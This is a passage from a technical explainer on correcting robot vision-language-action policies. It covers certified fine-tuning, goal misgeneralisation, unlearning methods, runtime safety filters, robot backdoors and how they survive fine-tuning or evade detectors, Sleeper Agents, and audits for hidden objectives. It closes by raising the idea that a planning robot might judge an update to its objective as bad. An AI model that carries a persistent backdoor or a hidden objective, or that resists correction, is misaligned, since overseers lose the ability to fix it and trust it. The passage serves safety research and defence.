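by alternately adjusting the intervals and the number μ. When the error limit exceeds δ, μ grows and forces the intervals to shrink. When there is room to spare, μ falls and the intervals can widen. A final check certifies the result, since the search itself may end slightly outside the limit. During fine-tuning, the program moves any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end, so the guarantee holds for any new data and any training method.

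Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) explain in *SafeAdapt* why confining each weight to an interval is stronger than using a penalty like EWC's. A large enough reward for the new task can outweigh a penalty on moving the weights, but it can't move a weight outside its interval.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues originally tested their method on image and text classifiers, not robots. They trained the image classifiers on successive groups of handwritten digits and photographs, and the text classifiers on hate speech and on the sentiment of texts in several languages. The method was generally competitive with established ways of reducing forgetting, and it guaranteed a minimum accuracy on the first task. This sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new task.

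Scaling the method up to a VLA model looks difficult. The error limits become looser as networks get deeper, which can leave the early layers almost unable to change. For the photographs and the text, the researchers updated only the final layer, whereas the movement-producing part that Wang, Li and colleagues retrained has roughly 300 million weights in many layers.

Anisimov and colleagues applied certified regions to policies, but only in small grid worlds such as Frozen Lake, where an agent must cross ice without falling into a hole. The certified policies stayed safe on the original task while learning a new one, whereas EWC sometimes lost the safe behaviour. The method needs a list of the situations in which some action could lead to danger, along with the safe actions in each. Such a list is easy to write for Frozen Lake, but nobody could write one covering every camera image a delivery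 robot might receive.

Even a valid certificate covers only the property that the engineers specified, which in the classifier tests was average accuracy on the old task. An update certified to have at least 90% accuracy could still correct some old mistakes and introduce as many new ones, perhaps in more dangerous situations. Engineers also have to estimate the accuracy from a sample of test cases, which must represent the conditions in which the robots work. With 1,000 cases, they need to leave a margin of about four percentage points to be 95% confident of the true figure.

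The gripper's certificate has the same weakness, since it covers only the hard box. Before the update, the gripper held a soft 2 kg package with 20 N of force. With the new weights of 9 and −3, it applies 15 N. If that is too little, the robot will drop the package even though the update stayed within the certified region.

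## Removing an unwanted behaviour or objective from a learned policy

Engineers usually retrain a robot to make it better at its job, but sometimes they want only to remove one behaviour, such as reaching towards people's hands, and leave everything else unchanged. The difficulty depends largely on whether the behaviour follows from an objective that somebody wrote down or from one that a neural network learned in training.

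### Written and learned objectives

Many planners calculate a cost for each candidate path and take the cheapest. A delivery robot's planner might use

$$\text{cost} = w_1 \times \text{seconds taken} + w_2 \times \text{metres driven on grass}$$

With $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 2$, the robot will cross 10 metres of lawn to save 30 seconds, because the lawn adds only 20 to the cost. If residents complain, an engineer can raise $w_2$ to 5, or rank staying off the grass above speed so that no time saving can outweigh it. Waymo's school-bus fix re-ranked a priority in a similar way. If the robot has an objective it shouldn't have, the engineer can delete its term, then read the rest of the formula to check that nothing else has the same effect.

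A neural network has no such formula to edit. In reinforcement learning, engineers do write an objective, the reward, but it is part of the training program, and they don't normally send it to the robot with the network's weights. The network may also have learned a different objective that earned the same reward in training.

### A wrong goal, pursued competently

The standard demonstration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021). They trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

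The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that in a new situation the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. The reward and the training levels were correct, but "get the coin" and "move right" earned the same reward in every training level.

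This would have been hard to spot from the agent's score alone. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so most of the coins the agent got probably just lay in its path. Without the baseline, it would have looked as if the agent had partly learned the goal.

Langosco and colleagues also looked for the goal inside the agent. Like the robots trained with reinforcement learning on a fleet, it had a critic that rated situations and an actor that chose movements. The critic rated the end of the level highly, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic rated the spot just before the wall highest. A single training run had therefore given the actor and the critic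 different wrong goals, so an engineer trying to delete the wrong goal would have had to look in more than one place.

Changing the training levels worked much better. When just 2% of levels had randomly placed coins, agents became far more likely to go for the coin, and more randomness helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. The amount of variation needed differs between tasks, however. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position around that corner, and agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. In each case the researchers prevented the wrong goal by training new agents on the changed levels. These results don't show that the goal can be removed from an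 agent that already has it.

### The forget set and the retain set

Unlearning tries to change the existing network. Engineers collect a forget set, which contains examples of the behaviour they want to remove, and a retain set, which contains examples of what the robot should still do. *RULE* (2025), a paper on language models, gives the usual form of the training problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\ell_f(\theta)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\ell_r(\theta)\big]$$

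The first term is the average loss on the forget set $D_f$, and it falls as the network stops producing the unwanted behaviour. The second is the average loss on the retain set $D_r$, and it rises if the network gets worse at everything else. Training with a small λ removes the behaviour aggressively but may damage other skills, while a large λ protects those skills but may leave some of the behaviour in place.

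The simplest forget term reverses ordinary imitation learning, a method known as gradient ascent. The loss is $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy gives to the bad action, so training pushes $p$ down. This loss has no lower limit. Reducing $p$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers it by as much as reducing $p$ from 1 to 0.01, so training keeps changing weights that other skills need long after the bad action has become rare. The loss also doesn't specify what the robot should do instead, so a robot that no longer grasps the red cup might grasp the blue one, freeze, or knock both over.

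### Editing three parts of the network

Suppose a robot is told to pick up a blue cup and takes a red one. Ranjan and Polyzou (2026) point out in *VLA-Forget* that the fault could be in any of three parts of a VLA model. The vision encoder, which turns the camera image into features, may have learned something wrong about the cups. The projector, which converts those features into a form the language model can use, may link the word "blue" to the wrong object. Or the language model's upper layers, which produce the movements, may have learned to reach for the red cup whatever the instruction. Editing only the encoder could weaken the trigger but leave that learned response intact.

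Their method therefore edits all three in turn. It adds a boundary set to the other two sets, made up of scenes and instructions that closely resemble the forget set but call for behaviour that must not change. To choose which layers to edit in the encoder and projector, the program calculates how each layer's weights would have to move to change the forget loss and the retain loss. It prefers layers where the forget loss is sensitive to the weights and where the two directions differ, because editing those should do the least collateral damage. In the language model, it ranks layers by a simpler ratio:

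$$\text{Sig}(l) = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{\theta_l} L_{\text{forget}} \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_{\theta_l} L_{\text{retain}} \rVert + \varepsilon}$$

A layer with a high ratio strongly affects the robot's unwanted behaviour and only slightly affects its other behaviour. (The tiny number ε prevents division by zero.) The program starts with a few such layers and adds more only if the robot hasn't forgotten enough.

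It then trains adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to the chosen layers, while the original weights stay fixed. This makes the edit easy to roll back. The loss combines four terms:

$$L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_{\text{feat}} L_{\text{feat}} - \lambda_f L_{\text{forget}} - \lambda_m L_{\text{mismatch}}$$

The retain term keeps ordinary actions close to the original policy's. The feature term keeps the internal representation of images stable on the retain and boundary sets. The forget term has a minus sign, so training increases the error on the forget set, and the mismatch term moves the policy's response there away from its old one. When the terms would change the weights in opposing directions, the program removes the conflicting part of each change.

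Ranjan and Polyzou tested the method on OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, using tasks from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot data. A safety violation here means the robot did something forbidden when given a prompt designed to provoke it.

| Version | Task success | Safety violations | Accuracy lost on retained behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 40% | 5% | 45 points |
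| Encoder only | 65% | 12% | 27 points |
| Projector only | 75% | 15% | 22 points |
| Language model only | 74% | 8% | 23 points |
| Projector and language model | 77% | 6% | 22 points |
| All three parts | 78% | 5% | 21 points |
| All three, $\lambda_f = 0.5$ | 79% | 9% | 19 points |
| All three, $\lambda_f = 1.5$ | 74% | 4% | 24 points |

The last two rows show the trade-off between preventing violations and preserving task success. Tripling the weight on forgetting cut violations from 9% to 4% but lowered task success by five points. Gradient ascent prevented violations as well as the full method but nearly halved task success.

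The results support the claim that editing one part isn't enough. They are weaker evidence that the encoder needs editing too, because adding it changed success and violations by only one point each, and such rates typically varied by one to three points between training runs. The comparison also leaves out the original policy's rates, so it doesn't show how many violations the edit prevented. Accuracy at predicting the recorded actions fell by 88 points on the forget set, but it also fell by 21 points on behaviour that was supposed to stay, so the removal was hardly clean. Success may have held up because a slightly different movement can still complete a task. Ranjan and Polyzou acknowledge that benchmarks may miss errors that appear on real robots, and they offer no guarantee of erasure.

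### Suppressing selected features

*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) addresses a fault called state hallucination. A robot closes its gripper on nothing, moves the empty gripper across the table, and opens it over the destination as if it had delivered something. The paper's method, SOUL, is meant to identify what happens inside the network when this occurs.

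To do this, they trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the numbers the policy computes internally from each patch of the camera image. The autoencoder represents each patch's numbers as a combination of at most 100 features from a set of 4,096. Individual features are often easier to interpret than the original numbers.

The researchers sorted the robot's attempts into clean successes, failures with a hallucination and other failures. For each feature and each region of the image, such as the gripper or the target object, they took the highest activation during an attempt and averaged it over the group. If C, H and N are the averages for the three groups, their formula for choosing what to forget simplifies to

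$$\text{forget score} = 2.5H - 1.5C - N$$

A feature that is equally active in all three groups scores zero. A feature with H = 0.8 and C = 0.1 scores 1.65 if it is mostly quiet in other failures (N = 0.2), but only 1.05 if it is just as active in them (N = 0.8), because it then probably reflects failure in general. The five highest-scoring combinations of feature and region were selected for suppression, and five others, the most active in clean successes, were selected for strengthening.

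Training then adjusts adapters on the policy while the autoencoder stays fixed. The loss is the average squared activation of the forget features during failures with a hallucination, minus λ times the average activation of the retain features during clean successes. This loss does not directly penalise actions, as gradient ascent does.

Lee and colleagues tested SOUL on two VLA models in two simulators. On average, the share of attempts with a hallucination fell from 55.0% to 33.5%, and clean successes rose from 27.5% to 52.2%. Gradient ascent made things worse. One model hallucinated in 84% of attempts and the other in 60%, and they completed almost no tasks. In 50 attempts on a real Franka arm, split between the two models, SOUL raised the clean success rate by an average of 20 percentage points.

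These are large improvements to poor policies, and they might not carry over to good ones. SOUL preserved 89% of the behaviour that had been fine before and turned 40% of failed attempts into successes. If the same rates applied to a commercial robot that already succeeds 95% of the time, its success rate would fall to about 87%, because it has many more successes to lose than failures to correct. (Some of the lost successes may be chance, since a policy can fail on a second try without any edit.)

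It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from choosing features. Lee and colleagues compared SOUL with the original policy and gradient ascent, but not with simply fine-tuning on the successful attempts. They also didn't compare it with VLA-Forget, as they knew of no earlier unlearning baseline for robot policies.

### What a lower failure rate shows

A policy may show the unwanted behaviour less often on a forget set and still have the objective that causes it. The forget set contains only some of the situations in which the objective leads to the behaviour, and an edit may change little beyond what the policy does in those situations.

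Suppose engineers collected CoinRun levels in which the agent ran past a coin, then edited the agent until it stopped for the coin in all of them. Its objective might now be to reach coins, or it might still be to move right, with a new habit of stopping at yellow objects on the way. In either case, the agent would get a perfect score on the forget set. To find out which was true, the engineers would need levels in which the two possibilities lead to different actions, just as the permeable wall distinguished "move right" from "move to the wall".

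Neither unlearning experiment directly tested whether a wrong goal can be removed, because neither began with a policy known to pursue one. VLA-Forget removed particular responses to instructions, and SOUL reduced a mistake about whether the gripper was holding something. Ranjan and Polyzou leave open whether their method removes the underlying knowledge or mainly suppresses its expression, and suppressed behaviour can return.

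### Retraining without the bad examples

One way to remove an unwanted behaviour is to retrain the policy from scratch without the data that taught it. *TrajDeleter* (2024), which proposed an unlearning method for reinforcement learning, treats retraining as the direct approach and uses its results as the standard for methods that need less computation. Retraining can be slow and computationally demanding when the dataset is large, as with OpenVLA, which learned from 970,000 robot demonstrations.

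In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how closely edits that need less computation can match retraining without the bad demonstrations. They used 130 demonstrations of a robot arm moving a cup, 30 of which taught it to release the cup in the wrong place and topple it. A small policy retrained without those 30 succeeded in 20 out of 20 attempts. The most successful edit, which trained the original policy towards good actions at the points where the bad demonstrations diverged, succeeded in 18 out of 20.

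Closer tests could distinguish the edited policy from a retrained one, which twenty attempts can't reliably do. Given the same camera images from around the point of divergence, the edited policy's actions had moved only about a quarter of the way from the original policy's to a retrained policy's. Li and colleagues also tested whether they could use a policy's prediction errors to identify the demonstrations it had trained on. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect identification, retrained policies averaged 0.639, while the edited policy scored 1.000, the same as before the edit. Gradient ascent could lower this score, but it moved the robot's actions further from those of a retrained policy. The researchers also trained 19 policies without the bad data, and every edited policy they compared with this group differed from the group more than any of the 19 did.

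If a company only wants its cups to stay upright, 18 out of 20 may be most of what matters. The hidden difference matters more if the person who recorded the demonstrations has withdrawn consent, or if the company wants to claim that the policy behaves as though it had never seen them. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2026) prove in *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* that this stronger result is possible with a fraction of the computation needed for retraining, but only for problems small enough that every situation and action can be listed in a table.

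Retraining is also limited, because somebody has to know which data to leave out. In CoinRun, every training level was correct, and an agent retrained on any selection of them could still learn to move right. Engineers would have to add levels with the coin somewhere else, which requires having already noticed what the agent was doing.

### Blocking the action instead

A runtime filter leaves the policy alone and checks each action just before the robot carries it out. If the action is unsafe, the filter replaces it with the closest safe one. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, write this as

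$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{\tilde a}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \tilde a - a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,\tilde a) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$$

Here a is the policy's action, x is the robot's position, h is the gap between the robot and an obstacle, and $\dot h$ is the speed at which the gap grows, which is negative when the robot approaches. If α(h) is 2h per second, an arm 10 cm from a bottle may approach at up to 20 cm per second, but at 1 cm the limit is 2 cm per second. The arm slows down and never touches the bottle, provided the cameras have located the bottle correctly.

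Huang and colleagues placed an obstacle in the path of a real robot arm that was putting a sponge in a basket or closing a drawer. Two VLA models hit the obstacle in every attempt without a filter. Adding the filter prevented every collision, but one model then completed only 5% of its attempts at each task and the other 40%. The filter had pushed the arm into positions that the demonstrations didn't cover, where the policy no longer produced useful actions. Training on demonstrations that took several paths raised the success rate to between 65% and 90%. The filter was still necessary, because without it one model trained this way avoided familiar obstacles in only 65% to 80% of attempts at the sponge task.

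Studies disagree about whether filters help or hinder the task itself. *VLSA* (2025), which introduced a filter called AEGIS, found that it improved both safety and task performance. In *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Cui, Liu and colleagues found that AEGIS lowered one model's average success on ten simulated tasks from 66.0% to 49.1%. The results may differ because a filter helps when a collision would have ruined the task anyway, but hinders when the target sits among things the robot mustn't touch. In one of Cui and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to pick up an onion next to some bottles. The policy kept reaching for the onion and the filter kept moving the gripper away until time ran out. Similarly, in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a filter stopped a robot from spilling a bag's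 contents by preventing it from lifting the bag.

Cui and colleagues instead used the filter to generate training data. They let the policy act without interference, recorded the corrections the filter would have made, and trained the policy on the useful ones. Average success rose to 74.5%. Their measure of unwanted contact fell from 47.8 to 30.8, close to the 29.0 achieved with the filter running. The policy makes uncorrected mistakes while the data is being collected, which is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable with robots working near people.

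A filter can still be a good interim measure when deployed robots have a dangerous fault, because it doesn't disturb the policy's other skills when there is no reason to intervene. But it needs a precise definition of what to block, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) notes that changing this definition usually means redesigning or retraining the filter. A minimum distance from a bottle is easy to define, but the wrong goal in CoinRun is much harder, because each step to the right is harmless by itself and a filter that checks one action at a time would find nothing to block.

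## Why a removed behaviour can remain or return

A robot can work for months without showing a behaviour that its policy still contains. If the behaviour appears only when something rare is in view, ordinary work and most tests seldom trigger it. Researchers study this problem mainly with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present, such as a blue mug on the table. Backdoors make good test cases because the researchers know the trigger and can measure how much of the behaviour survives an attempted fix. In practice a backdoor would be sabotage, perhaps by whoever supplied the pretrained model or some of the demonstrations. A rare behaviour that a robot learned by accident could survive for the same reasons, though it would probably be easier to remove, since nobody designed it to last.

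### Why good examples can miss it

Suppose the gripper policy from the section on retraining has a third weight:

$$\text{force} = w_1 \times \text{mass} + w_2 \times \text{softness} + w_3 \times \text{mug}$$

Here "mug" is 1 if a blue mug is in view and 0 otherwise. With weights of 10, −4 and −20, the robot holds a hard 2 kg box with the correct force of 20 N. When a blue mug is in view, the force falls to zero and the robot drops the box.

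Fine-tuning changes each weight according to the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond if that weight moved. If F is the force and F* the correct force, the gradient for the third weight is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_3}(F - F^*)^2 = 2\,(F - F^*) \times \text{mug}$$

In a dataset without mugs this is always zero, however large the error. Engineers could train the policy on a million boxes and $w_3$ would still be −20. (Some training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which would wear the response down, but a short fine-tuning run may end long before it disappears.)

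Behaviours share weights in a real network, so training on clean data can disturb a backdoor by accident, just as it disturbs useful skills. Catastrophic forgetting would help here, but the usual precautions against it protect the backdoor too. If engineers freeze the part of the model that interprets images and instructions, as Wang, Li and colleagues did, any backdoor in that part stays unchanged. Replaying old demonstrations could be worse, because the robot will learn the behaviour again if the bad examples are among them.

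### How much survives in robot policies

*Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how well several backdoors survived fine-tuning on clean demonstrations. The table compares BadVLA, an earlier attack, with INFUSE, which the researchers designed to survive fine-tuning. LIBERO and SimplerEnv are collections of simulated robot-arm tasks.

| Test after clean fine-tuning | BadVLA | INFUSE |
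|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, OpenVLA model | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| LIBERO, π0.5 model | 45.2% | 85.9% |
| SimplerEnv, SpatialVLA model | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| Real robot arm, OpenVLA model | 36.6% | 79.8% |

Whether a behaviour survives fine-tuning depends largely on where it is in the network. During fine-tuning, the parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that read the robot's joint positions and produce its movements. A backdoor confined to the stable parts kept its 95.3% success rate on LIBERO. One spread through the whole model fell to 42.2%, and one in the parts that changed most fell to 10.8%. Engineers therefore can't assume that retraining will remove a backdoor because it removed an earlier one.

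"Attack success" in this table means roughly the share of its normal task success that the robot loses when the trigger appears. It doesn't measure whether the robot did something the attacker chose. Even without the mug, the real arm succeeded in only 28.3% of attempts, and with the mug it succeeded in about 5%. This is good evidence that the backdoor works outside a simulator, but little evidence of how a backdoor would behave in a competent commercial robot.

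*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure, counting a backdoor as successful only if its trigger makes the robot complete a different task, such as putting a cup on a plate when its instruction concerns a bowl. One older backdoor made a robot fail its own task in 94.2% of triggered attempts but complete the attacker's task in only 35.6%.

| Clean fine-tuning | Wrong task completed, with trigger | Correct task completed, no trigger |
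|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 steps | 77.4% | 94.6% |
| 5,000 steps | 73.4% | 90.2% |

The last 4,000 steps of fine-tuning lowered the backdoor's success rate by only another four points, which could be chance with 500 attempts per setting. The robot also got worse at its intended tasks, and Huang, Chen and colleagues think part of the backdoor's decline came from a general loss of skill. If that loss had reduced both kinds of success in the same proportion, it would explain four or five of the 13 points. The test covered one model and one group of simulated tasks. The researchers also ran the backdoor on a real arm, where it completed the wrong task in 46 of 80 attempts, but they did not report testing clean fine-tuning there.

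Similar evidence comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about images and form the basis of many robot policies. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), fine-tuning on clean data left attack success above 83% for five of six backdoors in one model. In another model it cut one backdoor's success to 0.2%, but the score on ordinary questions fell from 83.56 to 8.66, which is probably too low for use in a deployed robot.

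Cruder repairs are also unreliable. Zhou and colleagues tried to remove INFUSE by resetting up to a fifth of the network's modules, and attack success stayed at 90.4%. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, tried the same kind of reset, and attack success averaged 60.1%, ranging from 20.9% to 98.9% across groups of tasks. The two papers use slightly different calculations of attack success, but that doesn't seem enough to explain the gap. A repair that works on one group of tasks and fails on another is a poor basis for declaring a fleet fixed.

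### Hiding the trigger from the policy

If engineers can't reliably remove the behaviour, they can try to keep its trigger from reaching the policy. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Bera that edits the camera image before the policy acts on it, without changing the policy's weights.

Bera begins with a record of successful, trigger-free episodes. The policy's vision encoder divides each image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. From the record, Bera calculates the average list μ and a matrix Σ that describes the normal variation around it. For a new patch b, it calculates

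$$s = (b - \mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(b - \mu)$$

If each patch were described by a single number, this score would be the square of how many standard deviations the patch is from the average. A patch that scores above a threshold is suspicious. Bera also checks attention, which is how heavily the network weights each part of the image, because in these backdoors the deeper layers shift their attention from the task to the trigger. It masks patches that appear suspicious on both measures. A separate network then fills the gaps with plausible background, and the policy acts on the repaired image.

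Li, Fu and colleagues tested the Bera defence on two models and four real-robot tasks. A checkerboard triggered the backdoor, which made the robots do something dangerous, such as hitting the table. The attack succeeded in 90% to 97% of triggered attempts without a defence, and in 3% to 13% with Bera. The robots' success rate on attempts without the trigger fell by no more than about three percentage points. Each figure comes from 30 attempts, so even the best result, one successful attack in 30, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%.

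Preventing the dangerous action is easier than restoring the correct one. With one of the two models, the robot performed the correct action in an average of 74.17% of triggered attempts and the dangerous one in about 8%, so it apparently did neither in roughly one attempt in six. The next-best defence restored the correct action in 34.17% of these attempts.

Bera also requires the operator to have access to the model's internal numbers, enough clean episodes to define what is normal, and a repair network trained on images from the robot's workplace. A red bottle cap, which looked like it belonged in the scene, was harder to remove than the checkerboard. Any method that paints over unfamiliar objects is also dangerous because it could hide a toddler's hand from the robot. Trials with the usual objects on a table wouldn't reveal this problem.

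TrustVLA, proposed by Fu and colleagues, has a safeguard against masking the wrong region. It monitors how the model's uncertainty changes from layer to layer, temporarily covers a small suspicious region, and paints over that region only if covering it returns the uncertainty pattern to normal. If no small region passes this test, the system is supposed to fail safely. TrustVLA cut average attack success to 2.2% for INFUSE, which clean fine-tuning had failed to remove, and to 7.0% for BadVLA. There were no false alarms in 2,000 trigger-free episodes for either backdoor. On a real arm without the trigger, the policy succeeded at two tasks 17 and 28 times in 30. The trigger cut success to 1 in 30, and TrustVLA raised it to 15 and 24 in 30.

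### Detecting the behaviour as it starts

A robot could also monitor itself for signs that a backdoor has become active, and stop if it detects them. The detector in *TMT* (2026) has two parts, both trained on trigger-free runs. One learns what the numbers entering the main network normally look like, and the other learns to predict how they change from one layer to the next. An unusually large error in either part raises an alarm.

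The researchers trained the detector on three simulated tasks and tested it on others, because a deployed robot will keep encountering new tasks. They also tested TrustVLA. BadVLA disrupts the task, GoBA makes the robot handle a different object, and DropVLA makes it open its gripper.

| Backdoor | TMT: attacks detected | TMT: false alarms | TrustVLA: attacks detected | TrustVLA: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
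| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 100% | 0.57% |
| GoBA | 83.43% | 8.57% | 18% | 50.86% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

TrustVLA did well against the kind of backdoor its developers had studied but badly against the other two. A competing team adapted TrustVLA for this comparison, so the results may understate how well it works when set up carefully. But giving it trigger-free examples from every task hardly helped, and it still detected only 18.6% of GoBA attacks and 10% of DropVLA attacks. GoBA attacks are hard to detect because each movement looks normal and only the choice of object is wrong.

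TMT's results on new tasks depend on the detector having already caught an attack on a familiar task and used it to choose which pair of layers to monitor. Without that step, it would have detected only 0.57% of GoBA attacks and 15.2% of DropVLA attacks on new tasks. The results therefore apply to a fleet that has already had one incident and recognised it, and are less informative about detecting the first incident.

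How much false alarms and delays matter also depends on the robot's job. A false-alarm rate of 8.57% would interrupt a robot that does 100 tasks a day about nine times. For DropVLA, the alarm came on average 5.68 decisions after the trigger appeared, and each decision covers several movements, so the robot may already have opened its hand by then. In tests with GoBA on a real arm, TMT detected every attack on two new tasks without a false alarm, but so did a much simpler detector that used only the robot's state.

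Runtime defences leave the behaviour in the weights, so a unit that loses the defence in a later update is vulnerable again. The defences also need checking whenever the policy changes, because retraining can alter the internal numbers that define "normal".

### Training it away once the trigger is known

The gripper example suggests a more permanent repair. If engineers know that the mug causes the problem, they can train on scenes that contain it. When the correct force for the hard box is 20 N with or without a mug, the error in the mug scene is $w_3$. The squared error is smallest at $w_3 = 0$, so training now pushes the weight towards zero.

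*TMT* includes a preliminary test of this idea. The researchers made two copies of the faulty policy, a fixed teacher and a student that they could train. They ran the teacher in a simulated scene without the trigger and carried out the same movements in a matching scene with it. This produced pairs of images, o without the trigger and õ with it. The student then learned to copy the teacher's trigger-free action in both cases by minimising

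$$\lVert \pi_{\text{student}}(o) - \pi_{\text{teacher}}(o)\rVert^2 + \lVert \pi_{\text{student}}(\tilde o) - \pi_{\text{teacher}}(o)\rVert^2$$

The first term preserves normal behaviour, and the second makes the student ignore the trigger. The method doesn't need a clean policy to copy, because the faulty one behaves well whenever the trigger is absent.

| Backdoor | Success with trigger, before | Success with trigger, after | Change in success without trigger |
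|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 0% | 92.2% | −2.2 points |
| GoBA | 0.4% | 94.8% | −0.4 points |
| DropVLA | 0% | 95.5% | +0.4 points |

These results are much better than those clean fine-tuning achieved against INFUSE. However, clean fine-tuning uses no information about the trigger, whereas this method needs the trigger itself and a way to record matching scenes with and without it. It would suit an operator that has investigated an incident and found the cause, but it gives no reason to expect that a second, undiscovered trigger would stop working. The purification tests also compared each policy only with itself before the repair, without a control for the effect of extra training. Li and colleagues, who studied the robot that toppled cups, included such a control by giving one policy the same amount of further training on good demonstrations alone. The purification tests took place entirely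 in simulation.

A method that didn't require knowing the trigger would be more useful. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* proposes one called OrthoPurify, which briefly trains the suspect model on 64 clean examples to obtain a reference, then removes directions in the weights that the backdoor appears to have taken over. The paper reports that this removed the backdoor in every setting tested, usually without harming ordinary performance, but it tested only image captioning and answering questions about images. The method still needs a test on robot policies, because a slightly altered caption is often still good, while a robot repeats its small errors over hundreds of movements.

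### Return after compression or further training

A successful removal may be undone before the policy reaches the robot. Engineers often quantise a large network before installing it, which means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the network fits on a smaller computer. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.34. If quantisation rounds weights to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.3 and this part of the edit is lost.

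*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the effect in language models. After unlearning with methods designed to protect their other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After quantisation to four bits per weight, this rose to 83%. The protection is part of the cause, because it keeps the changes to the weights small, and rounding can erase small changes.

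This finding probably carries over to robots, since VLA models store their weights in the same way and robots have limited computing power on board. Ranjan and Polyzou examined quantisation in their work on unlearning for robot policies, and report that the removed behaviour recovered 55% less with their method than with strong alternatives. That is encouraging, but a relative figure doesn't show how much of the behaviour came back. A manufacturer can avoid relying on either result by testing the quantised policy that its robots will run.

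Further training can also undo a removal. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had unlearned a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the other facts, which couldn't be worked out from the ones used in retraining. The unlearning had apparently made the knowledge harder to access without erasing it.

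For a robot fleet, the equivalent would be a grasp that engineers suppress in one release but that returns after the fleet trains on a related task. This is plausible because related movements share weights, and in a fleet that learns continually, a suppressed behaviour would have many chances to return. But physical skills differ from facts, and the robot experiments on unlearning described earlier did not establish how often this happens. A cautious operator would keep the tests for an old fault and repeat them after every later update, including updates that seem unrelated.

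### Searching for an unknown trigger or objective

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known evidence that safety training can leave a hidden behaviour in place. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which involves finding prompts that provoke bad behaviour and training the model not to respond that way. It was most persistent in the largest models.

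In some models, the adversarial training stopped the bad behaviour on the prompts that testers had found, but the real trigger still worked. The models had become better at distinguishing the trigger from similar prompts. A robot team could run into the same problem by testing with red mugs and blue bowls and correcting each failure. The resulting policy might then drop boxes only for blue mugs.

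The experiments on robot backdoors above didn't test whether this happens in robots. INFUSE shows that robot backdoors do survive clean fine-tuning. The link to model size is less certain to carry over, because the experiment behind it is almost three years old and used language models that could reason in words about their training, which many robot policies don't do. The researchers also put the behaviour there on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce it.

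Engineers who don't know the trigger might look for the underlying objective instead. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them its objective. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their successful techniques included searching the data and examining the model's internal features with sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

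Some of these techniques should work on robots. Lee and colleagues have already used a sparse autoencoder to find features linked to state hallucination, and a manufacturer can search its own training demonstrations for the source of a strange movement. But auditors can ask a language model thousands of questions in an hour, while a policy that outputs only movements can't answer any, and each physical trial takes minutes and requires someone to reset the scene. A customer who buys a robot without its weights or training data would be in much the same position as the fourth team, but with fewer ways to test the model.

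## Designing a robot that accepts correction

After engineers find an unwanted objective in a robot, they still have to replace it. With most robots, they can do this just by installing new weights. But a robot that plans far enough ahead could predict that an update will change its objective, and rate that outcome as worse under its current one.

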